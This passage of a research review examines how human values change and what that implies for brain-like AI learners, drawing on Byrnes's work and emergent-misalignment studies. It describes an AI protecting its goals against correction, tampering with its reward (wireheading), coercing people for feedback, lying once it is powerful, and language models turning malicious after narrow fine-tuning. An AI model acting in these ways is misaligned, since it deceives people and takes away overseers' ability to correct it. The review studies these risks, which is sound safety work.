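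The researchers then reproduced the pattern in a computer model, in which news reports shifted one attitude and that shift changed the others. But the survey can't show that real attitudes changed this way, because something else, such as the mood on campus, could have moved them all at once.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides what changes. In the legal experiment that Simon describes, one piece of information made people decide more often for the side it favoured and also shifted their judgements on barely related questions. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, review such experiments and attribute the shifts to the same process of fitting beliefs together. This is good evidence that beliefs can influence one another. But the participants had only just read about the case, so the experiments can't show how a belief system changes when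 someone has lived by it for ten years.

### Tight links and stable opinions

The models also predict that tightly linked beliefs are harder to change. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues tested this in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017), using surveys of 18,795 American adults from nine presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. They divided people into three groups by how interested they were in the campaign. For each group, they estimated how opinions about a candidate, such as thinking him honest and feeling hopeful about him, were connected. This gave 54 networks, one for each group and each of two candidates at every election.

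The average length of the shortest path between two opinions measures how tightly a network is connected, and it is lower when links are stronger or more numerous. It was 2.44 in the least interested groups and 1.80 in the most interested. Groups with tighter networks rated the candidates more consistently before and after the election (path length correlated at −0.66 with stability), and their ratings predicted their votes better (−0.71).

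These correlations are strong, but they compare the networks of whole groups rather than individual people. Careless answers could also explain part of them. If uninterested people tick boxes more or less at random, their opinions will seem both loosely connected and changeable between surveys. Dalege and colleagues conclude that tightly connected attitudes should change in an all-or-none way, but they did not test that prediction.

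### Two clusters or one?

They link their work to an older theory that important attitudes behave like categories, so that people are either for or against something, while unimportant ones vary along a scale. If values behaved like categories, people's scores on a value should form two clusters with few people in between.

The evidence from religious converts doesn't fit this well. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the Hong Kong research, Christians and non-believers differed most on tradition, but only by about 0.9 standard deviations, or about 1.5 after correcting for the unreliable questions. So even on tradition, we would expect one cluster with most people near the middle.

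Particular beliefs, such as whether God exists, may divide people more sharply. But even two clear clusters would not show that anyone had switched abruptly from one to the other, because most people in each could have held the same belief since childhood.

### Does inconsistency come before change?

If people change to make their beliefs fit together, those with the least consistent beliefs should change most. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021) tested this with 979 Americans who were at least slightly hesitant about the safety of genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Four times over about a month, participants answered questions about their moral beliefs and about what doctors, scientists, friends and others thought. Between the second and third rounds, most read a message about safety based on reports from the National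 Academies of Sciences.

The researchers calculated how inconsistent each person's beliefs were before the message, using the same kind of energy score as the models. Inconsistency correlated only weakly with the size of the later change, at 0.12 for food and 0.16 for vaccines. With a correlation of 0.16, about 55% of the less consistent half of people would change more than the typical participant, compared with 45% of the more consistent half.

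The score did not predict which way people would change. On average, 46% moved towards accepting the food or vaccines and 42% became more sceptical. We would expect this from the model, because someone with mixed beliefs can become consistent by accepting all the favourable ones or by rejecting them. Dalege and van der Does suggest that people may take whichever route is easier, but leave that for future research.

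Random error could also produce a nearly even split. People who answer carelessly will seem inconsistent at first and then seem to change in either direction. A control group read no message, but the researchers left it out when they tested whether inconsistency predicted change, so we can't tell from the result how much of the change was due to the message.

The best evidence about values comes from Daniel and colleagues, who tested whether young people with incoherent values later changed more. They combined 13 samples from six countries, with average ages from about 6 to 15 at the start. Participants rated or ranked their values two to six times, three months to two years apart. The researchers measured how far each child's priorities departed from Schwartz's circle and from the pattern typical of the child's own sample.

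Of the 88 correlations between poor fit and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The pooled correlations were 0.15 to 0.20 when fit was measured against Schwartz's circle and 0.29 to 0.40 when it was measured against the sample's own pattern. The link was about as strong in young children as in adolescents.

Careless answers are a problem here too, and they seem to have inflated the results. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 when the researchers measured change as the difference between two surveys, but from 0.15 to 0.29 when they used the trend across three or more surveys, which one careless answer affects less. Not all the samples had three surveys, so the comparison isn't exact, but some real link probably remains.

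The link could exist even if inner conflict doesn't cause change. Daniel and colleagues suggest that children might adopt the more coherent values of the people around them. They also point out that a child whose priorities are already shifting may look incoherent, in which case the incoherence would be a result of change as well as a sign of more to come.

The study doesn't show that the same is true of adults. The researchers chose young people because adults' values rarely change enough to study. They also measured how much values changed, not how suddenly, so a child whose priorities shifted steadily over two years would count the same as one who changed overnight.

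### Warning signs

As a valley becomes shallower, each nudge moves a ball in it further, and the ball takes longer to roll back. In the same way, a person's moods or opinions should fluctuate more and recover more slowly as a jump approaches. Researchers call the slower recovery critical slowing down. They look for it by checking whether each rating of mood or opinion increasingly resembles the one before.

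Suppose that half the effect of a bad day normally remains the next day. If that share rises to 90%, the effect takes almost a week to fall by half instead of one day. If the disturbances stay the same size, the variance of the person's ratings becomes about four times as large.

Most research on these signs in people concerns mental illness. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* reports on a man with a history of depression who rated his mood ten times a day for almost eight months. His moods began to recover more slowly before he relapsed, about four months into the study. The pattern also correctly indicated that his symptoms would get worse rather than better.

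The same paper tested the method on 122 young adults at increased risk of mental illness, who rated their mental states daily for six months. In the main analysis, the method correctly predicted the direction of change for only one in four of them, which was no better than chance. In a second analysis it beat chance, but was right for only about one in five.

*Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (Cui, Olthof and colleagues, 2025) concludes that early studies found warning signals before sudden changes, but later studies found them weak and inconsistent. *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, another 2025 review, also reports that larger studies have raised doubts about these signals.

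Cui and colleagues argue that many studies did not give the theory a fair test. It applies only if the person starts in one stable state, if researchers look shortly before the change, and if they measure something that is becoming unstable. In *Early warning signals in psychopathology*, for example, adolescents rated their feelings ten times a day for six days, and researchers checked their symptoms a year later. If someone became depressed in the tenth month, the ratings probably ended too early to show any warning signs.

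People with rapidly changing bipolar disorder may not start with one stable state. As they get better, their moods should fluctuate less, which is the opposite of what the warning signs would suggest. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* gives this lack of a stable state as one possible reason the method missed some episodes. It also found that greater variability gave more warnings than slower recovery did, but more of them were false alarms.

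*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) uses a different method, which records a person's usual range of moods and gives a warning when a running average leaves that range. In simulations, accounting for weekends and unpleasant events brought warnings up to 16 observations earlier. But the method needs a long baseline (300 ratings in the simulations). It also detects that someone's average mood has already shifted, rather than that a stable state is weakening.

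They set the method to give one false alarm in about 370 observations, or roughly one a year for someone who rates one mood a day. Even that rate could be too high for predicting conversions. About one in ten of the non-Christians in the Hong Kong survey converted within three years. If ten such people rated one mood a day for three years, we would expect about 30 false alarms and one conversion.

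Researchers are still working out which signals to use. According to *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, the WARN-D project plans to test several kinds because it "remains to be seen" which are predictive.

### Sudden gains in therapy

Psychotherapy provides better evidence that people can change suddenly, because many clients fill in a questionnaire at every session. A sudden gain is an unusually large drop in symptoms between two sessions. *Sudden Gains and Sudden Losses in the Clients of a "Supershrink"* (Hansen, Lambert and Vlass, 2015) cites studies in which 17%, 39% and 50% of clients had one. In most of the studies it cites, these gains made up about half or more of a client's total improvement.

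The percentages vary partly because researchers define a sudden gain differently. Hansen and colleagues count changes that fall in the most favourable 10% for clients at the same stage of therapy. A client who completes four questionnaires has three chances to qualify. If those chances were independent, 27% of such clients would have at least one sudden gain by definition alone.

Many clients kept their gains after therapy ended. That fits hysteresis, because the improvement outlasted the treatment that may have caused it. But a client may also stay well because she learned a useful skill or left a bad job.

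These studies measured symptoms rather than values. A man who recovers from depression may start seeing his friends again within a week, but he probably valued them all along. Sudden gains therefore show that a person's state of mind can improve quickly, but they don't show that the person's priorities can change that fast.

### From groups to one person

The models describe what happens inside one mind, but researchers usually estimate belief networks from many people at once, and patterns across people can differ from patterns within one person. For example, people who take the most painkillers tend to be in the most pain, yet each of them usually feels less pain after taking one. A network based on differences between people would show a positive link between painkillers and pain, although the link within each person is negative.

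Dalege and van der Does partly avoided this by removing each person's average answers before estimating the links, but they still had to assume that one network fitted everyone. Dalege and colleagues explain that it is hard to estimate a network for each person because tightly linked beliefs may hardly vary from one week to the next. Researchers can't tell which beliefs move together if none of them move. The people most likely to change abruptly, according to the models, may therefore be the hardest to study.

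A jump is also hard to distinguish from a steep but smooth change. In the tanh equation for the average belief, suppose outside pressure rises from −0.05 to +0.05. If the links are just too weak for a jump (b = 0.95), the average rises smoothly from −0.42 to +0.42. If they are just strong enough (b = 1.05), it rises from −0.58 to +0.58, with a jump partway. With noisy answers and only two surveys, these would look much the same. Removing the pressure would distinguish them, because the average would return to 0 in the first case but stay at about 0.37 in the second.

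The studies of converts and extremists didn't measure values often enough to show whether people jumped from one stable outlook to another or moved there gradually. The Hong Kong survey measured values only twice, and the Dutch panel and Klausen's life histories of jihadists didn't measure them at all.

Researchers could come closer by recruiting people who plan to attend an event like the Unification Church's workshops, where about one in ten attendees went on to join the church. They could ask about beliefs and values every day, starting several weeks before the event and continuing after people joined or left. But the questions might affect the result. In the study of food and vaccines, participants' beliefs became more closely linked over the month, and the largest increase came after they had filled in a questionnaire but before they had read any messages.

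## Which of these changes could happen in a brain-like learner?

Nobody has built a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), so we have to infer from the brain's principles of learning and motivation which human changes one could undergo. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has made the most detailed proposal. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts he was still revising in 2026, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies rewards.

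### Two subsystems

The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep region involved in learning from rewards. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that this subsystem starts out useless and becomes useful only through experience. Genes supply its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning speed, but it has to learn all its content, including concepts such as "dog" and "debt".

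The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it works from birth. It contains ready-made reactions, such as a circuit that makes mice run from an approaching bird. It also contains the reward function, the built-in rule that scores what happens as good or bad. Pain scores badly, for example, and food scores well when the animal is hungry.

The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt, so it can't directly make anyone want to repay one. The learned value function attaches value to the idea of repayment. When something turns out well or badly, the brain assigns credit or blame to whatever the person is thinking about at that moment. Someone who enjoys a new kind of cake comes to value the idea of that cake, and plans that include it become attractive. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares this arrangement to "actor-critic"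 learning, in which one part of a program chooses what to do and another estimates how good the results will be.

In this model, a desire is a learned value attached to a concept, so people can't want something they have no concept of, and hearing that something is rewarding has much less effect than experiencing it. Byrnes has read about how cocaine acts on the brain but has never taken it, and he is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it.

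Engineers call any such estimate a "value", even one about something as specific as a cake. A value in the psychological sense would be an estimate attached to a much broader concept, such as honesty or safety, that comes up in many plans. That estimate could change while the reward function stayed the same. Similarly, in Kruglanski's theory of radicalization, recruits find a new way to satisfy an old need to matter.

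### Does the cortex really start empty?

Byrnes says that neuroscientists rarely ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so it is hard to tell how many agree with him. One argument for his view is that the brainstem seems to control most of what newborns do. This is hard to test, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

He also argues that the genome is too small to specify the brain's detailed wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or about one bit for every six of these cells. Genes therefore can't specify each cell's connections. But they could contain general rules that produce useful wiring, just as a short computer program can draw an intricate pattern.

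Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, add evidence from maps of the mouse brain. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons in total. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning system needs many copies of a few cell types, whereas each innate drive needs its own specialised circuit. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support, because they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The cortex could also contain innate knowledge in its connections even if it has few cell types.

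The main rival view is that much of the cortex's content is innate. According to Byrnes, evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining, in which engineers train a network on one set of data before it learns from another. Byrnes replies that areas of the cortex have a similar structure even though they handle tasks as different as vision, language and planning. This similarity is easier to explain if each area learns its task from the signals it receives.

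How far an artificial learner's values might move depends partly on which side of this disagreement is right. If people are born with ideas of fairness or kinship in the cortex, those ideas may limit how much experience can change their values, and the values of a learner without such ideas could drift further than any human's. If Byrnes is right, the limits come mostly from innate drives, and engineers would have to build those drives into the learner to get the same limits.

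Byrnes also claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, ultimately come from the reward function. He points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that MuZero, a game-playing AI system, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem can produce complex social feelings, but not that every value begins there.

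### Will advanced AI work like a brain?

Today's large language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Byrnes argued in January 2026 that they were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whereas a brain-like algorithm could do anything people can. But engineers might match human abilities with a design quite unlike a brain, and in a talk published as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, Byrnes accepted that this may make his work less useful.

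*Social agency*, a forum post from May 2026, questions whether Byrnes is right about people. He uses ordering a cake as an example of planning ahead, but the post suggests that he is following a socially learned association between being hungry and ordering food. If much of human behaviour works this way, religious converts may change more by copying their friends than by revising their own estimates of what is good.

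The problem of changing values doesn't depend on every detail of Byrnes's model, though. A system that learned from rewards and kept learning while in use could have it even if it were otherwise unlike a brain.

### Learning that never stops

Engineers usually train a language model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. After that, telling the model something new changes only its temporary activity. The brain does not separate training from use. Suppose a brain-like learner believes that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads studies in which minimum wages did not cause unemployment. It would reconcile the two by revising its long-term understanding of economics, whether it read the studies during training or years later at work.

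Byrnes considers this continual learning essential to general intelligence. A person without it couldn't remember anything new. But the process that updates knowledge also updates learned values, so a safety test can show only what the learner wanted at the time.

Freezing the learned values while letting knowledge grow would not fully solve the problem. The learner would form new concepts with no well-tested value attached, and the meanings of its old concepts would change. A fixed preference for "helping customers", for instance, could lead to different behaviour once the learner changed its idea of who counted as a customer.

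### A smooth change and a sudden choice

A learned value can change smoothly and still cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a learner can work with a certain group or alone. It values working with the group at V = 1 and working alone at 0. Each time it works with the group, it receives a reward r and revises its estimate by the same kind of rule that describes dopamine's role in learning:

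change in V = 0.1(r − V)

The group used to be helpful, but now every session goes badly and gives a reward of −1. After n bad sessions, V = −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Bad sessions so far | V | Option with the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Group |
| 1 | 0.80 | Group |
| 2 | 0.62 | Group |
| 3 | 0.46 | Group |
| 4 | 0.31 | Group |
| 5 | 0.18 | Group |
| 6 | 0.06 | Group |
| 7 | −0.04 | Alone |

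Someone who saw only the learner's choices would see it return to the group after each of the first six bad sessions and leave after the seventh. Yet V fell by only 0.11 in the seventh session, about half as much as in the first. The timing depends on the learning rate and the value of the alternative. With a rate of 0.01, the learner would leave after 69 bad sessions. With the original rate and an alternative worth 0.5, it would leave after three.

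V has no tipping point, so this is not a jump between attractors. One good session with a reward of 1 would raise V from −0.04 to +0.06, and the learner would prefer the group again. But once the learner works alone, it has no more sessions with the group, so V stays at −0.04 even if the group becomes helpful again. The choice to work alone can therefore last as long as a change with hysteresis would, unless the learner occasionally tries options it rates as worse. Similarly, someone who has left a church and never goes back can't find out whether they would now enjoy the services.

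Reflection can change a choice even faster. If the learner discovers that the group has been stealing from customers, the plan to work with the group brings theft to mind and may lose its appeal at once. Fasting lost its appeal for Nina in the same way when she stopped believing that it pleased God.

### Sorting the human cases

The human cases differ in where the change enters the system.

| Human cases | Point of entry | Counterpart in software | Evidence about the effects of experience? |
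|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion, radicalization, psychological trauma | Experience and reflection | Ordinary learning in use | Yes |
| Injury to the frontal lobes | Damage to learned machinery | Lost, corrupted or badly edited weights | Very little |
| Dopamine drugs, brain stimulation | Altered reward or learning signals | A changed reward function or learning rule | Only indirectly |

Changes through experience have the clearest counterpart in a brain-like learner, because they could happen while every part of it worked as designed. The surveys of converts and of people living through wars are therefore more relevant to ordinary learning than the story of Phineas Gage.

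But experience can also act on the steering subsystem. Byrnes cites a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes mice more aggressive after they win fights, and Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can strengthen or weaken innate drives. When young Israelis came to care more about the security of society during the war in Gaza, they may have learned new estimates, or the danger may have strengthened an innate fear. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. A software learner without that innate fear could change only in the first way.

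Damage to the frontal lobes is damage to the learning subsystem. EVR, who could list sensible options but couldn't act on them, seems to have kept his knowledge of the world while the estimates that should have guided his choices stopped working properly. Something similar could happen in a program that stored its knowledge and its learned values separately, if the values alone became corrupted. A fault in a program that mixed the two might look nothing like EVR's condition. His case is therefore evidence about how brains organise knowledge and motivation, but not about what a healthy learner would come to want after years of experience.

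Altered signals have a more direct counterpart, because a reward function in software is code that someone can edit or break. The learner might even tamper with it itself. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

A change to the reward function can also take effect before the learner has learned anything new. Suppose a learner scores each plan for curiosity and for pleasing its supervisor, then adds the two scores. A plan that scores +0.8 for curiosity and −0.5 for pleasing the supervisor has a total of +0.3, so the learner pursues it. If an engineer doubles the weight on pleasing the supervisor, the total immediately becomes −0.2 and the learner drops the plan. Restoring the old weight would make the learner pursue the plan again. Similarly, Mr B.'s enthusiasm for Johnny Cash disappeared when his stimulators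 ran down.

However, a false signal can have lasting effects if the learner learns from it. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1 every time the learner thinks about a worthless project. Under the same rule as before, 20 such thoughts would raise the project's value from 0 to about 0.88. Repairing the sensor would stop the false rewards, but the value would fall only if later experience corrected it. The woman in Madrid who still prayed after her attacks of religious certainty had stopped may be a human example. Engineers who found such a fault would have to undo the learning as well as repair the sensor.

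### What would be different in software

An artificial learner would have no brain tissue to injure and no hormones, so it could go through something like puberty only if engineers built that in. Byrnes thinks they could easily add simulated hormones or a virtual body if intelligence turned out to need them.

Its social drives would probably differ too. Byrnes expects developers to leave out human drives such as sympathy, guilt and the wish for status unless someone works out how to copy them, because people who lack some of these drives can still be highly intelligent. Without them, the learner would have no innate reason to seek friends or respect, so the personal bonds that drew people into the Unification Church and jihadist groups might have little effect on it. If engineers copied these drives to make the learner care about people, a group might also be able to win it over more easily.

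The learner could also change faster than any human. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, the two years that jihadists typically took to radicalize would become about a week. A week is close to a lower limit, because much of what changes people happens in conversations and events that a fast computer can't speed up.

Engineers can save a copy of an artificial learner, which would preserve its earlier values exactly and provide the "before" measurement that most research on conversion and brain injury lacks. They could also give two identical copies different experiences and compare them afterwards, which no one can do with a person. If a change went badly, they could return to the earlier copy, but they would lose anything useful learned since.

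Engineers could also look inside the learner, but they might not find out what it valued. Byrnes points out that its knowledge would consist of millions of unlabelled entries, some as hard to describe as the habits of a charming salesperson, and that these would keep changing while researchers studied them. A company that kept pausing its system to check could fall behind a less careful competitor. He suggests an easier alternative, which is to keep a separate estimate of how much each innate drive contributes to a plan's appeal. Engineers could then see, for example, that a plan appealed to the learner because it satisfied curiosity, even if they couldn't understand the plan. But these estimates are also learned, and may be wrong when the learner meets something new.

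## How predictable would value change from experience be in such a learner?

An engineer overseeing many brain-like learners would want to predict four things: how far their values will shift on average, which learners will change most, when the changes will happen, and what the learners will value afterward. Research on people supports some of these predictions better than others.

| What to predict | Example from people | What the evidence supports |
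|---|---|---|
| The average shift | People value security more in wartime | Often the direction, and usually a small change |
| Which individuals change | Young people with incoherent values change more later | Slightly better than guessing |
| When they change | Moods may fluctuate more before a relapse | Weak and inconsistent warnings |
| What they change to | Religious experiences after seizures draw on the patient's own culture | The likely options, but not which one |

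The average shift in values is the easiest to predict in people, but those predictions may not apply to a learner without human fears. Engineers could instead give many copies of the learner the same experiences and measure their average shift.

Copies of one learner start out identical, so only their experiences and any randomness in the program can make them differ. Engineers couldn't use a questionnaire to predict which new copy was most likely to change, but they might be able to predict it from a log of each copy's later experiences.

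The timing of a value change should be easier to predict in such a learner than in people, provided engineers can find the relevant estimates inside it. The learner that left its group after seven bad sessions showed no sign of leaving in its earlier choices, but its estimate of the group's worth had been falling since the first bad session.

The values a learner acquires would probably depend on its surroundings, and engineers would know much of what it had read. But a learner that thinks fast might reach ideas that no human culture has held.

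### Innate drives and the shaken jar

Adults keep learning all their lives, yet their values mostly change slowly, so continual learning need not change values abruptly. But a learner running at 100 times human speed would do twelve years' worth of thinking in about six weeks, so even if its values were as stable as a human's, they could drift noticeably within a few months.

*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (Byrnes, 2023) offers a reason for adult stability. Byrnes accepts that genes predict a good deal of adult personality and that parenting has little lasting effect outside cases such as abuse. He also believes that people learn their goals from experience, starting from nothing. These claims seem to conflict, because parents control so much of a child's experience.

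He answers that people never stop learning. As adults move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living. They settle into the ones that their innate reward function scores well, even if their parents discouraged them. Parents also can't see a child's thoughts. They may praise obedience a few times a day, but a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded each time they have one.

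If Byrnes is right, many different histories lead to similar values. An engineer who knew a learner's reward function could then roughly predict the values it would end up with, without knowing every experience it would have.

But innate drives leave a lot about values undetermined. If genes explained half the variation in a trait, people with identical genes would still differ from one another about 71% as much as people in general. Estimates of how much genes explain also come from people in ordinary environments, and a learner's environment might be nothing like those. Byrnes cites the change in American views on gay marriage as evidence that adults keep learning, but the change also shows that the same innate drives can support opposite opinions.

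A reader commented on the post that early experiences may fix some things for life, because one lifetime is too short to explore all the possible ways of living. Byrnes accepts that childhood phobias and regional accents can persist in this way. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says that nobody yet has a detailed theory of how genes lead to adult motivations. Engineers therefore couldn't yet calculate a learner's eventual values from its reward function.

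### A learner that protects its goals

A learner might also try to keep its values from changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and has spent years on a disarmament project. He refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would suffer if he stopped caring about it. Any agent with goals for the distant future has a similar reason to keep them.

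A learner could protect its current values by avoiding experiences that might change them. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A software learner could also alter its own learning rate, or build a way to inspect each change to its desires and cancel those it disliked.

Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a certainty. Some young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, yet many people are glad their desires have changed over the decades. A learner might also not notice a change in time, just as the philosopher Théodore Jouffroy did not notice that he was losing his faith.

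Goal preservation could make a learner's values stable without making them easy to predict. The learner might preserve whatever goals it happened to acquire first, which could depend on its training environment or even its random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Goal preservation would also protect bad values as firmly as good ones, so engineers might find a mistake and be unable to correct it.

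### Replaying experiences on a copy

Engineers could test some predictions by replaying experiences on a saved copy of the learner. Suppose a learner stops caring about honesty between Monday and Friday. If engineers had saved a copy on Monday and logged everything the learner perceived after that, they could put the copy through the same week. If the copy changed too, they could repeat the week without one conversation, then without another, until they found one whose removal changed the outcome.

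They could also test a learner before giving it a new job, for example by running 100 copies through recordings of last year's work, each with a different random seed. If none of the copies changed, the true chance of a change under those conditions would probably be below 3%.

A recording is useful only while the copy acts as the original did. If the copy asks a customer a new question, the log contains no answer. Engineers would then have to simulate the customer, and the copy might react differently to a simulation. Tests run in advance also cover only the experiences that engineers think to include. Replay would therefore be more useful for explaining a change after it happens than for ruling one out beforehand.

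### Updating desires too much or too little

Engineers might try to prevent value change by turning off updates to the learner's desires while letting it keep learning facts. Byrnes sees problems both with doing this and with leaving the updates on.

If the updates continue, the learner's desires increasingly match its reward function, including any mistakes in it. A learner rewarded for positive feedback might force people to give it by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The result is partly predictable, because engineers can read the reward function and ask what would score highly. They still couldn't predict the learner's exact methods, just as nobody can predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

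If engineers stop the updates early, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting, the learner's concepts still change as it learns more. Suppose it wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking him out of his faith would be helpful in some ways but not in others. A person would think it over and draw on their social instincts, but a learner without those instincts might choose almost at random, do nothing, or replace its idea of helpfulness with a new concept that it didn't care about.

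Byrnes offers no solution, but in his 2026 notes he describes a related "value drift dilemma". If engineers leave all of a learner's values open, they can't work out what it will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge, but locking values in rules out moral growth, and the fixed values may fail after those changes. He leans towards leaving values open, partly because human societies already live this way. He also expects the learner to use foresight to preserve what matters to it, though he says goal preservation is not certain.

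### Thought, tipping points and power

A learner's values could also change without any new experience. Byrnes believes that thinking hard about philosophy could by itself severely shift a learner's concepts. It is easier for engineers to choose what a learner reads than what it thinks about, and they may only be able to find out where a long train of thought leads by letting a copy of the learner finish it. Studies of converts and extremists give little evidence about the effect of thinking alone, because many of these people were also spending time with new friends.

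Small differences in experience could also have large effects if the learner's beliefs and values support one another strongly enough to create a tipping point. In the tanh equation with strong links (b = 2), a believer's average settles at 0.77 under an outside pressure of −0.26, but at −0.99 under a pressure of −0.27. An engineer who could measure pressure only to the nearest tenth couldn't predict which would happen. Because of hysteresis, easing the pressure slightly would not undo the change. Far from the tipping point, the same small difference would have little effect, so a learner could be predictable for years and then briefly unpredictable. Nobody knows whether brain-like learners would have such tipping points.

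Some situations, such as having far more power than anyone else, would be unfamiliar to both the learner and its engineers. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes stages a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether honesty would survive such power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. The pessimist thinks a very capable learner could lie with so little risk that getting caught would never occur to it. The optimist replies that Byrnes is really protecting his pride in being honest, since he worries even about lies that the other person wouldn't mind. Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but won't do so automatically. While a learner is weak, fear of getting caught and pride in being honest could produce the same behaviour, so tests might not show which one motivates it.

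### A small risk, many times over

Human studies are too small, and their measurements too noisy, to rule out rare reversals of values. Suppose one person in a thousand reversed their values each year. About 19 of the 1,599 people in the Dutch panel would then have reversed theirs over twelve years. But about 400 participants had value rankings in 2020 that correlated below 0.47 with their rankings in 2008, and we couldn't pick out the 19 among them. At the same rate, most likely none of the 46 Hong Kong converts would have reversed their values in three years.

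Such a risk matters more when a learner has many copies. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of reversing its values in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of getting through one year without a reversal is 0.999. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 learner-years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a learner had a one in 1,000 chance of a reversal each year, the chance of at least one reversal in 1,000 learner-years would be about 63%. Those learner-years could be 1,000 copies running for a year at human speed, or ten copies running for a year at 100 times human speed. To keep the chance of any reversal below 1%, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000. Engineers would need roughly 300,000 learner-years of testing without a reversal to be reasonably confident that the risk was that low.

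But copies would not be independent, because they would share a reward function, early training and software updates, and might all read the same persuasive argument. The table shows how this dependence affects 1,000 copies over one year if each still has a 0.1% risk.

| Source of the risk | At least one copy changes | All copies change | Average number that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each copy | 63% | Almost never | 1 |
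| Half separate, half shared | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Entirely shared | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Shared causes lower the chance that at least one copy goes wrong in a given year, but raise the chance that all of them go wrong at once. They also make testing less informative. If 1,000 copies face the same conditions and none changes, engineers may learn little more than they would from testing one copy.

### What language models add

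Researchers can deliberately change today's language models and measure the results, though these models are not brain-like learners. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding, such as that AI should enslave humans. Its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the extra training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

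Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, had not expected it, and call it emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not produce the effect when users in the examples explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to imply.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably training on insecure code makes models misaligned. They trained 12 openly available models, using two random seeds for each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds. These were among the largest, so size helps to predict which models will change. For three others, whether they became misaligned depended on the seed.

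The timing varied too. The model Qwen3-235B showed no detectable misalignment until after step 24 of 40 with one seed, and until after step 12 with the other. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the model they tracked kept improving at its task as it became more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein's test could also have missed small changes that began earlier.

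Byrnes doubts that stopping early would work for a brain-like learner. It would probably learn the bad desire, "don't get caught misleading people", before it learned "don't mislead people", because it can see at once when someone is annoyed.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after narrow training. The model's internal activity before the training explained 20% to 50% of the differences between questions. However, they built their predictions using scores from models that had already changed, so they weren't forecasting the change. They also trained one model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. None clearly avoided misalignment, so in that case, at least, the schedule made little difference to the result.

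Misalignment can also spread from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. If brain-like learners could affect one another in this way, a change in one learner's values could change the values of many others.

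Language models can also change their answers without any retraining. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after long conversations or reading. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%, compared with 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. After reading political texts, Claude shifted more, by 18.4% compared with 13.5% for GPT-5, so which model seemed more changeable depended on the situation. The debates also used questions on which models often disagree, which may have made large shifts more likely. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, but in a brain-like learner, such a shift could become permanent.

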